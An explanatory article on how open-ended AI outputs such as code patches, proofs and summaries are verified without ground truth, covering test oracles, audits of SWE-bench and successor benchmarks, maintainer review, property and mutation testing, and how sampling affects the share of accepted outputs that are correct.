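# Ground truth and verification for open-ended AI outputs: tests, formal proof, experiment and expert review

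## What ground truth is, and why open-ended outputs lack it

In AI evaluation, ground truth is the fact that a verdict on a system's output should match. It must hold independently of that output. A tumour, for example, is malignant or benign whatever a diagnostic model answers. For much of the history of machine learning, evaluators recorded such facts in advance as labels and counted how often a model's answers matched them. Language models now also write software, mathematical proofs, research reports and legal analysis. These outputs are open-ended, meaning that many different texts could satisfy the same request. Since there is no complete list of right answers to compare them with, evaluators run tests on software, have a computer check a formal proof, carry out an experiment, or ask experts or a model that stands in for them. Developers use the resulting verdicts to compare and train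 models, so errors in the verdicts can affect both.

### What an answer key supplies

A multiple-choice exam is a closed task. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes grading as deciding whether a response belongs to the set A of correct answers to a question. This is hard when A is large and nobody can list its members. Multiple choice shrinks A to a single option, so a grader who knows no chemistry can mark a chemistry exam by comparing two letters. Similarly, *AutoSciBench* (2026), a system that generates test questions for scientific AI agents, accepts only verifiable questions, meaning those with a unique answer that a program can grade by exact match.

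Multiple-choice answers are convenient to grade, but picking the right option is a different task from producing the right answer, and sometimes a much easier one. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to choose among the options of well-known benchmarks without seeing the questions. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly offers ten options, it chose correctly 41% of the time, where guessing would give about 10%. The answer key correctly showed whether the chosen letter was right, but people had read the score as evidence of something else.

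Answer keys can be at fault too. *AutoVerifier* (2026) presents a method for automatically comparing answers with a reference answer prepared in advance. It includes a manual review of 80 cases where the automatic verdict and the benchmark's label disagreed. The reviewers sorted these cases into four categories, only one of which was an error by the automatic grader. The others were an ambiguous reference answer, a question with several valid answers, and a probable mistake in the label or the reference.

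### Four outputs without a key

Suppose a model receives four requests. A programmer wants a patch for an accounting program that crashes on certain dates. A mathematician wants a proof of a conjecture. A drug company wants to know which protein a new kidney medicine should act on, called the drug target. A lawyer wants a memo on whether a client can enforce a non-compete clause.

Each request comes with a specification of what an output must do or say to count as correct. The mathematician's is the most precise, because the conjecture is already stated exactly. The programmer's is the bug report plus everything the program did properly before, most of which nobody wrote down. For the drug target, it is the empirical claim that acting on this protein will slow the disease in patients. The lawyer's is little more than "sound advice on the law as it stands".

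A verifier is anything that takes an output and returns a verdict. It may be a test suite (a set of programs that run the code and compare its behaviour with the expected behaviour), a proof checker, a laboratory experiment, a senior partner at a law firm or another model. A verifier that decides by judgement, such as the partner or the model, is called a judge.

A verifier makes a false accept when it approves a wrong output, as when a software patch passes every test but miscalculates interest in leap years. It makes a false reject when it turns down a good output, as when a law firm partner rejects a sound memo because it relies on unfamiliar cases. A stricter verifier makes fewer false accepts but more false rejects. A false reject wastes work, while a false accept lets errors like the patch's into a client's accounts.

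### The oracle problem

Software engineers met this difficulty long before language models existed. A test oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978, is a procedure that distinguishes correct program behaviour from incorrect. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker described programs as "non-testable" when no oracle exists for them, or when working out the right output is too difficult in practice. Many useful programs fit this description, because people often write a program to learn a number they do not have. Working out the correct number another way may take as much work as the program was supposed to save.

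*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, gives the standard formal statement of the problem. An oracle D maps each test *a* (an input and the observed response) to true or false. Ground truth G is an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, which the survey describes as unknowable in all but trivial cases. D is sound if D(*a*) implies G(*a*), so it never accepts wrong behaviour, and complete if G(*a*) implies D(*a*), so it never rejects right behaviour. In general, an oracle cannot be both. An oracle is easy to write for a program that squares its input, because the output must equal the input times itself, but few commercial programs have such a short specification.

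Testers therefore make do with partial oracles. Some faults, such as a crash, are obvious without a specification. An earlier version of the program can supply expected outputs, although it may contain the same bug. Testers can also check a known relation between outputs. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 can still check that the program returns the same value for π − 1.234, because the two sines are equal. A program that returned zero for every input would also pass that test. Cem Kaner, who taught software testing for many years, recalls in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* that he first learned to treat a reference program's results as the expected answer, but came to regard oracles as fallible rules of thumb.

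When partial oracles can't settle whether an output is correct, a person has to judge it. Barr and colleagues describe this as the normal situation in industry, but only 56 of the 694 publications on oracles they counted from 1978 to 2012 dealt with it.

### Why the truth is missing

Open-ended outputs lack an automatic ground truth for several separate reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

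Often the only problem is that too many answers are right. Two engineers can fix the same crash in different files with different code. Huyen points out in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that nobody can compile a comprehensive list of correct responses to an open-ended task, and comparing each patch with one engineer's version would reject most of the good ones. In mathematics, a rule can sometimes make the comparison work, since a program can determine that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number, but no such rule covers two legal memos that reach the same conclusion through different reasoning.

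A request may also leave open what would satisfy it. The programmer asks that the software "handle" the date 30 February. One patch rejects the entry and another changes it to the last day of the month. Until the programmer decides which behaviour the business needs, neither patch is correct or incorrect. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in an evaluation where models set questions for one another. A model may object that a question is ill-posed, for instance by showing that it has two incompatible readings. If the objection stands, the question is dropped and no model scores on it.

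Clearer wording does not help where people disagree about what is good. One partner at a law firm wants a memo to list every risk, while another wants a recommendation the client can act on by Friday, though both may know the law equally well. Huyen gives the example of a request for a good essay, where the difficulty is defining "good". An evaluator can pick one standard and apply it consistently, and the verdict will be true relative to that standard, but it will not settle which partner was right.

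The drug target is different because a right answer exists but nobody knows it yet. Only years of laboratory work and trials in patients will show whether acting on the protein helps. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, gives an everyday example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. With enough money and time, researchers can find answers like these, but seldom before the evaluation has to end.

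Finally, the people checking an output may have all the evidence and still be unable to assess it. Huyen notes that most people can spot a mistake in a first-grader's arithmetic, but few can spot one in doctoral mathematics. Marro and colleagues use the term "post-comprehension regime" for the point at which humans can no longer reliably write hard enough questions, confirm the reference answers or assess whole solutions. Proofs in a formal language can still be checked, because the kernel of a proof assistant (the small program that checks each step) needs no understanding of the argument, but there is no equivalent for the legal memo.

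A missing ground truth also makes it harder to check the evaluator. According to de Wynter (2025), in *Labelling Data with Unknown References*, people trust an evaluator either because they have tested it on examples with known labels or because they assume it can label correctly. Without labels, they have only the assumption and no evidence for it. De Wynter proposes replacing labels with a series of challenges that an evaluator will probably fail if it only appears able to label correctly. Under the proof's assumptions, such an evaluator has about a 1.6% chance of escaping detection after three rounds. But the procedure needs criteria that determine the right label, so anyone who uses it has to trust those criteria.

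### Is checking easier than producing?

Many plans for supervising capable AI systems rest on the idea that evaluating an output is easier than generating it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike defends this idea in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* with an example from software. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large code base, but they can much more easily check a suspected bug that a model points out.

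Factorisation is the clearest example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. Suppose someone multiplies two 1000-digit primes and asks for the primes back. As the mathematician John D. Cook explains in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), finding them is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second, because the checker only has to multiply. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly NP. Most of them believe, though nobody has proved, that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. That belief is weak support for a general rule that checking is easier than solving, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

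A small change to the task reverses the result. Suppose the task is to give any number that is the product of exactly two large primes. The producer can simply pick two primes and multiply them, but a checker who receives only the product has no known quick way to confirm that it qualifies. If the producer also supplies the primes, the checker can confirm it quickly. So how easy an output is to check depends heavily on the evidence that comes with it.

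Leike's bug report fits this pattern because it includes the place to look. Marro and colleagues make the same distinction for proofs. Checking one alleged error in a 50-page proof may be quite manageable even when confirming that all 50 pages are right is not. A confirmed error shows that the answer is wrong. If nobody finds an error, how much confidence that justifies depends on who searched and for how long.

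Outside mathematics, the work of checking an answer varies a good deal relative to the work of producing it. Wei notes that a sudoku is slow to solve and quick to check, that adding two 900-digit numbers takes about the same work either way, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) adds the examples of translation and of extracting one number from an irregular table in each of a million PDF files. To check such a number, someone has to open the file and find it again. Having a second model check the first adds little obvious credibility here, because the second model faces nearly the same task.

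Wei also points out that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work beforehand, such as writing an answer key. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek v3, a large language model, grade free-form answers to competition mathematics problems. They compared its grades with the correct ones using Scott's π, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The model scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. Checking often looks easy only because somebody else has already solved the problem. A reference does not always help, however. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, looking for the loop is simpler than working out whether the drawing is equivalent to a model answer.

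Experiments on whether models check answers better than they produce them need careful reading. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to hard open-ended mathematics problems and then checked their own steps. They consistently agreed with human annotators on a larger share of the steps than they had got right. But a model that approved every step without reading would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps it had got right, so the result shows only that the models checked better than blind approval would. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) corrects for this. If 90% of the candidate answers are right, it credits a verifier only for accuracy above 90%. In its experiments, open models trained on invented facts could recognise a fact before they could produce it. After retraining on a changed version of the fact, they produced only the new answer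 but still accepted both the old and the new.

The claim fails most plainly for a fluent summary of a book that the judge has not read. Huyen remarks that gibberish is easy to spot, but validating a coherent summary may require reading the book first. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read the novels for pleasure, but checking five summaries of one book still took an annotator about 11 hours. The team also tested how well models could pick out the unfaithful claims. They measured this with F1, a score that is lowered by both missed errors and false alarms and reaches 1 when there are none. Without the book, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.167. The best result with the whole book was 0.582, from Claude 3 Opus.

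Those models date from early 2024, and newer ones are better at reading. *PRELUDE* (2025) reports that models have largely solved the public part of NoCha, an earlier test of claims about novels. But *LLM-ReSum* (2026) found that model judges were still limited on texts averaging 27,000 words. Model judges can also score more generously than people. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), a model judge scored the faithfulness of summaries from five systems at 4.96 to 4.99, close to the maximum, while human raters gave 3.98 to 4.42.

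Even a more capable judge cannot reliably check a summary without the book. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had two models compare pairs of summaries of 25 classics and choose the more complete one in each pair. The prompt contained the two summaries but no text from the book. The judges' training data almost certainly included these classics, which makes the problem less serious. With an unfamiliar novel, a judge given only the summaries could compare how many events each mentioned but not check whether those events happened in the book, and an invented subplot might well count in a summary's favour. The judge also couldn't detect an important scene that both summaries had left out.

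A verdict of "more complete" from such a judge therefore supports only the narrow claim that one text contains more than the other. To conclude that "this is a good summary of the novel", one has to trust that the extra material is true. The same two questions apply to a passing test suite, a checked proof, a successful experiment and an expert's approval: which claim does the result establish, and what does one have to trust for it to do so?

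## Executable tests: how they decide and where they err

A test suite is easy to rerun, and its result does not depend on how convincing the code looks. The best-studied use of tests to grade AI models is SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs that Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released in 2023. Other teams have since filtered it, built successors to it and checked the test results by hand, so there is good evidence on how tests err.

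### How a SWE-bench verdict comes about

Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. A user reported a problem in a post called an issue. A developer then repaired it with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before they merge it into the code. The pull request contained both the repair and tests for it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how a grader uses them:

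1. The model receives the text of the issue and the repository (the project's code) as it stood before the repair. It does not see the tests.
2. The model edits the code. These edits are the patch.
3. The grader runs the fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass on the developer's repaired code.
4. The grader runs the pass-to-pass tests, which pass on both versions. If one of them now fails, the patch has broken something that used to work.
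5. The patch counts as correct only if every test in both groups passes.

In one task, a function called `kernS` in SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The new test gives `kernS` that text and checks that the result equals 2x/(x − 1). A developer who screened the task for OpenAI gave the test the best possible mark and wrote that it would "cover all possible solutions". Any correct fix would pass, but so would a patch that recognised this exact text, returned the right expression for it and still crashed on similar ones.

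A pass shows that the patched program behaved as expected on the tested inputs, on the machine where the tests ran. OpenAI draws a stronger conclusion, that a patch which passes the fail-to-pass tests solves the issue. That follows only if the tested inputs represent the others well, the expected results are correct, and the tests cover everything the issue requires. A fail shows that the program's behaviour differed from what the tests require, but the issue may never have required the same thing.

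### Tests that reject correct patches

In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether this was intended. The developers decided to phase the setting out. Their test requires the function to issue a deprecation warning with the exact wording they settled on while discussing the pull request. A model given only the user's question has almost no chance of producing that wording.

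OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for flaws. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if even one reported a serious problem. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague issue descriptions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, though the one-objection rule probably inflates that figure. OpenAI drew 500 tasks from the remainder and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new benchmark, up from 16% on the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed unfair tasks, not just hard ones.

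SWE-bench Verified still contained faulty problems. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were responsible for the remaining failures. It audited the 138 problems that its reasoning model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% the tests were too narrow and accepted only one particular implementation. In 18.8% they were too wide and checked for functions the problem description never mentioned. The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

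The example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that analyses Python code. A user asked for its diagram generator to show the types that programmers had declared for their variables. The developer who added this feature wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the user's request didn't mention, and the tests import that function by name. If a patch uses a different name for its helper, or has no helper, the test file fails to load and the grader records a failure without checking any diagrams.

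The wide test concerns SymPy's function `nthroot_mod`, which finds numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a, x = 0 is always a solution, and the issue describes a bug where the function leaves it out. For example, with a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, the answer should include zero because 289 = 17 × 17. The developer's pull request dealt with three separate issues, but the task description contains only this one. Models often added the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

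The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems, so it represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. Unfair tests make problems harder to solve, so they will be more common in a sample of hard problems than among the other 362. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, had earlier estimated in *SWE-bench Verified* that the error rate of the whole set was 5–10%. The choice of sample also hid tests that are too lenient, because they make problems easy and o3 would probably have solved those problems every time.

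A model can pass an unfair test if it has already seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly require, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later Django release. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about SWE-bench Verified. For certain tasks, each could reproduce the developer's fix or details of the problem text word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer one with longer tasks.

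It withdrew that advice in July 2026. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that began with an automated filter, which flagged 286 tasks as suspect based on the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models. Two separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents explored each repository and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the public tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true share may be higher.

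The faults fell into four main types. Some tests were too strict, a fault OpenAI had earlier called narrow tests, and others barely checked the requested feature. Some prompts pointed models towards the wrong behaviour, and others left out requirements that the tests enforced. OpenAI had earlier called this last fault wide tests, treating it as a flaw in the test rather than the prompt. OpenAI attributes much of the problem to why the tests were written. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check their own change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, and have no reason to allow for other solutions.

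### Tests that accept wrong patches

If about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of the tasks must have passed some broken ones. It may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement, or submitted an incomplete patch that passed because the tests checked too little. The engineers in OpenAI's audit chose such tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents.

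Researchers had found the same weakness in earlier benchmarks by adding tests. In 2023 the EvalPlus project gave HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, about 80 times as many tests, and the models' pass rates fell. UTBoost added tests to SWE-bench in 2025 and identified 345 wrong patches that the original tests had accepted. Extra tests reveal only the errors they trigger, so such counts are minimums.

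In May 2026, the start-up Datacurve launched a benchmark called DeepSWE and estimated how often its tests and those of a competitor, SWE-Bench Pro, misjudge patches. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, collected three attempts at each task from ten model configurations, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. For DeepSWE the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%. VentureBeat puts SWE-Bench Pro's total error at about a third, which is right only if both percentages are shares of all attempts. If they are instead shares of the wrong patches and the correct patches respectively, the overall error rate is between 8.5% and 24%. All these estimates depend on the language model's judgments, and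 Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark when it published them.

Disagreement between a model judge and a test does not show which of them is wrong. Faros AI, which sells evaluations that use such a judge, reviewed 152 patches that had failed SWE-Bench Pro's tests but scored well with its judge (*OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*). It classed 23% as valid solutions with a different design from the official one, 47% as near misses, such as a correct repair with a broken import, and about a fifth as errors by the judge. Faros AI also used a language model to do this sorting.

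Every benchmark of this kind comes with reference solutions that should pass their own tests, so running them is a way to check the benchmark without a judge. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran all 113 of DeepSWE's reference solutions, and every one failed because Kim's machine was missing a piece of software. After Kim installed it, four solutions still failed, even when run alone. The cause might be a faulty task, a test that gives different results on different runs, or a change in the surrounding software since Datacurve built the tasks. In any of these cases, a correct patch for those four tasks may well fail too. The first run also shows how a fault in the environment can look like a fault in the code, since a model that had produced the same 113 patches would have scored zero.

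### What working code can still get wrong

Maintainers want more from a patch than the right behaviour, since they will have to read and change the code for years. To measure how much difference this makes, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to merge them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so maintainers' decisions are far from consistent.

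To allow for this, METR expressed every result as a share of the human result. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score was 50%. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the test scores, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

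The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch did not fix the problem, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality. A patch that passes the tests but leaves the bug in place or breaks other code is a false accept. Poor quality is different, because a test of behaviour is not designed to detect long-winded code or code that ignores the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 4 Opus scored little better with maintainers than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failed patches had only quality problems.

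METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. The maintainers could not run the project's automatic checks. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and later models may do better.

METR also looked for false rejects, and its result seems to conflict with OpenAI's. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. But OpenAI, unlike METR, had selected problems that models kept failing. METR's sample was also small. If the tests wrongly rejected valid patches on 10% of issues, a sample of 27 would still include at most one such issue almost a quarter of the time.

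*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to turn maintainers' standards into a benchmark. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks, each spending over 40 hours per task. Ordinary tests check the code's behaviour, other programs check whether it follows the project's formatting rules and whether the patch changes files it shouldn't, and a language model assesses the quality of the changes. A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion the developers marked as a blocker.

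In one of the tasks, the model has to route every warning in a C++ program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The output is the same either way, so no test of the output can detect the problem. But if a maintainer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go to the file.

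FrontierCode also tries to handle narrow tests by having a language model rewrite them to fit the names and error messages in the submitted patch. The grader then runs the rewritten tests. This would help with a case like `get_annotation`, but it makes the verdict depend on the model changing only superficial details. A careless rewrite could remove the check that a faulty patch would have failed.

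In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a second version of the benchmark that puts more weight on thoroughness. If a prompt reports a bug that also exists in a neighbouring part of the code, the patch should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%, compared with its 54.6% on the previous version.

A thoroughness criterion resembles a wide test because both penalise a patch for omitting something that nobody asked for. They differ in whether a competent developer could have worked out the requirement from the prompt and the code. A developer could reasonably be expected to infer the need to fix a second copy of the same bug, but not the two unrelated issues in the SymPy task. In less clear cases, somebody has to judge what a developer should have inferred, and the test then applies that judgement automatically.

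The code that maintainers had merged was also an unreliable standard. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the merged change, and reviewers often found unhandled edge cases in the merged version. An AI agent that checked the tasks found a security hole in one project's code. The accuracy of the resulting verdicts is harder to establish. Lu and colleagues say that the first version of FrontierCode made 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but they apply this figure to false accepts in one place and to all errors in another, and it comes from the company's own analysis.

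### Where expected results come from

Every test contains an expected result, which somebody or something had to supply. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed 83 studies in which language models write tests or judge a program's output. They suggest asking what one would point to if someone challenged the verdict. Their example is a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. To find the right answer for 1900, a tester can turn to seven sources.

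| Source | Why the answer for 1900 should be "no" | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The written rule excludes 1900 | Mistakes and gaps in the rule |
| Another implementation | A separate program answers "no" | Faults that both programs share |
| Earlier version | The previous release answered "no" | Faults in the previous release |
| Current code and its tests | The program answers "no" today | Any bug already present |
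| A person | The tester knows the answer | The tester's mistakes |
| A model's own knowledge | A language model answers "no" | The model's mistakes, with no document to check them against |
| The run itself | No reason, since either answer is acceptable if the program does not crash | Every wrong answer that causes no crash |

The same line of test code can rest on any of the first six sources, and you can't tell which from the line itself. Mughal and Bilal argue that the source limits how far anyone can trust the verdict, but their argument is conceptual and they did not measure error rates. A careless specification can be worse than a well-tested program. Just over half of the studies they reviewed reached verdicts without any specification.

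SWE-bench uses two kinds of tests. Pass-to-pass tests check that a patch preserves behavior from an earlier version of the program. Fail-to-pass tests come from the developer who wrote the original repair, so they reflect both what the user wanted and how that developer's code behaves. When these differ, the tests are too narrow and can reject a patch that does what the user wanted.

Having a model guess a test's expected result takes the least effort, but it works badly with small models. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two small open models write tests for 114 competitive-programming problems. For each problem, they compared the models' expected results with the output of three programs that the benchmark listed as correct, using only inputs on which all three programs agreed. The 7-billion-parameter model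 matched that output 28% of the time, and the 9-billion-parameter model matched it 50% of the time. Much larger models may well do better, but a test with a wrong expected result rejects every correct program, so even a modest error rate is a serious problem.

A common shortcut is to keep the model's test input and take the expected result from a single program known to be correct. Liang and colleagues found that this can overstate the advantage of one test-writing method over another. They compared a simple method with one that also altered the inputs in search of better ones. With a single reference program, the second method's rate of catching faulty programs was 12 to 13 percentage points higher. The advantage shrank to about 2 points when the other correct programs also had to agree on the expected result.

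The lost gain came largely from invalid inputs. Suppose a problem guarantees a list of at least one number and a test supplies an empty list. A correct program may do anything in that case, but the test still counts as catching a faulty program whenever that program behaves differently from the reference. Two doctoral students reviewed 300 inputs on which the correct programs had disagreed or failed to finish. By the study's weighted estimate, both students considered 94% of such inputs invalid and 4% valid. The valid 4% mean that programs judged "correct" can still disagree on legitimate inputs.

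### Property-based, differential and mutation testing

Most of the tests described so far check a few inputs that a developer picked. In property-based testing, the tester instead writes a rule that every output must obey, and a program generates hundreds or thousands of inputs and checks each output against the rule. The SymPy patch that handled only "(2*x)/(x-1)" would soon fail such a test. Nobody has to work out the expected result for each input, so the method is useful when the right answers are unknown.

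But the rule is usually weaker than the full specification. "Every leap year is divisible by 4" is true, but a function that wrongly classifies 1900 as a leap year satisfies it. Random inputs can also miss rare cases. Only seven of the years from 1 to 3000 are divisible by 400, and a random sample of 100 years from that range has about a four-in-five chance of missing them all. Testers can steer the generator towards such cases if they think of them in advance. The method can also reject correct programs if the generator produces inputs that the specification forbids.

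Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and treats any difference in their outputs as a possible bug. Unlike a rule, which only constrains the answer, the second program gives a complete expected answer for every input. Cognition quotes a recent example from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for AI agents. The agent has to write a faster version of the part of NetworkX, a Python library, that decides whether two networks have the same structure. The grader compares the agent's program with NetworkX 3.4.2 on many kinds of network, including empty ones and ones where a point links to itself. A separate check requires the agent's program to run at least 5,000 times faster than NetworkX.

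If NetworkX has a bug, this comparison will accept a program that copies the bug and reject one that fixes it. That is arguably right for this task, because the program is meant to be a drop-in replacement and existing users may rely on NetworkX's current behaviour. It would be wrong if the task were to write a correct program. An output can also differ from NetworkX's without being wrong. Two networks can often be matched in several equally good ways, so the grader checks whether the agent's matching is valid instead of comparing it with NetworkX's.

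The value of a second program depends on how independently it was written. Mughal and Bilal rank an independently written reference above a comparison among existing programs, and they rank agreement among several programs by the same language model last. If a model misreads a problem in the same way three times, its three programs will agree on the wrong answer.

Mutation testing assesses the tests themselves. A tool makes small deliberate changes to a working program, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and runs the test suite on each altered copy, known as a mutant. If no test fails, the suite has missed a fault. Suppose the tests for the leap-year function try 2023, 2024 and 1900. A mutant without the rule about 400 gives the right answer for all three years, but a test for 2000 would catch it.

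Some mutants survive because the change doesn't affect what the program does, so no test could detect it. Mutants also tend to resemble typos, whereas real faults often come from a misunderstanding or a forgotten requirement. A tool that alters existing code cannot produce a mutant of a feature that nobody wrote. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by using incorrect programs that people had submitted. FrontierCode also relies on real faults. When a model writes tests with its patch, the grader runs them on the original, still buggy code, where they must fail. This shows that the tests detect something the patch changed, but not that they would detect a partial repair.

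A high score for catching faults is not enough on its own, since a test with an absurd expected result fails every mutant and every correct program too. Liang and colleagues therefore use two measures for a test suite T:

- Fidelity(T) = correct programs that pass T ÷ all correct programs tried
- Kill rate(T) = faulty programs that fail T ÷ all faulty programs tried

Low fidelity means many false rejects, and a low kill rate means many false accepts. Mutation testing easily produces the faulty programs needed to measure the kill rate, but measuring fidelity requires correct programs that differ from one another, and no tool produces those as easily. The tests for pylint's diagrams could catch every mutant of the developer's code and still reject any solution without a function called `get_annotation`. To find such cases, Lu and colleagues had each task's author write a valid solution very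 different from the reference, as well as a deliberately wrong one that tried to pass. If the valid solution failed, the author knew that the criteria were too rigid.

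## What a pass shows after search, training or prior exposure

A test suite's fidelity and kill rate describe how it performs on the sample of programs used to measure them. Developers may have a model write a hundred programs and keep one that passes, or train the model on the test results. Sometimes the model can look up the official fix. The outputs that pass then differ from the sample, and most of them can be wrong even if the tests had a low error rate on it.

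### How many accepted outputs are correct

Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, s the chance that the verifier accepts a correct output, and f the false-accept rate, which is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. For a test suite, s is the fidelity and f is 1 minus the kill rate. Of all outputs, a share ps is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is therefore:

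ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the tests accept every correct program (s = 1) and 2% of wrong ones. If a model gets half its programs right, 10,000 programs include 5,000 correct ones, which all pass, and 5,000 wrong ones, of which 100 pass. About 98% of the passing programs are correct. Suppose instead that the task is harder and the model gets only 1% right. The 100 correct programs pass, but so do 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about a third of the passing programs are correct. The tests have the same error rates in both cases. To reach 98% on the harder task, they would have to accept only one wrong program in 5,000 instead of one in 50.

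If f is zero, every accepted output is correct, even when correct outputs are rare. Formal proof checkers come close to this, but they occasionally have faults.

### Drawing many samples and keeping one

A common way to get better results from a model is to draw many samples and submit one that passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the chance that the submitted output is correct. If the samples are independent and the system picks at random among those that pass, this chance is the share given by the formula above multiplied by the chance that at least one sample passes. Drawing more samples raises only the second factor.

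On the harder task, 100 samples include at least one correct program 63% of the time, but the submitted program is correct only 32% of the time. It is wrong 63% of the time, and in the other 5% no program passes. Even with unlimited samples, the chance of submitting a correct program never rises above 34%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such a ceiling in real results. They selected programs with HumanEval's original tests and then checked them with the much larger EvalPlus suite. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the EvalPlus tests more often. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

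They also calculated when to stop sampling if a correct submission scores 1 and a wrong one scores −4. For all four models they compared, the best limit was five samples or fewer, even if computation was free. A model solves the easy tasks within a few samples, so later samples go to hard tasks, where p is low and a pass is less likely to be correct.

A stronger model can have a higher f, the share of its wrong programs that pass the tests. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A strong model's wrong programs may well be near misses, which are harder for tests to catch. Stroebl and colleagues found that passes from weaker models were less trustworthy, but they measured the share of passing programs that were wrong. That share can be low for a strong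 model even when f is high, because the model writes few wrong programs. If it gets 90% of its programs right, about 97% of its passes are correct even when f is 31%. Because a false-accept rate measured on one model doesn't carry over to another, Iyengar advises measuring it again whenever the model changes.

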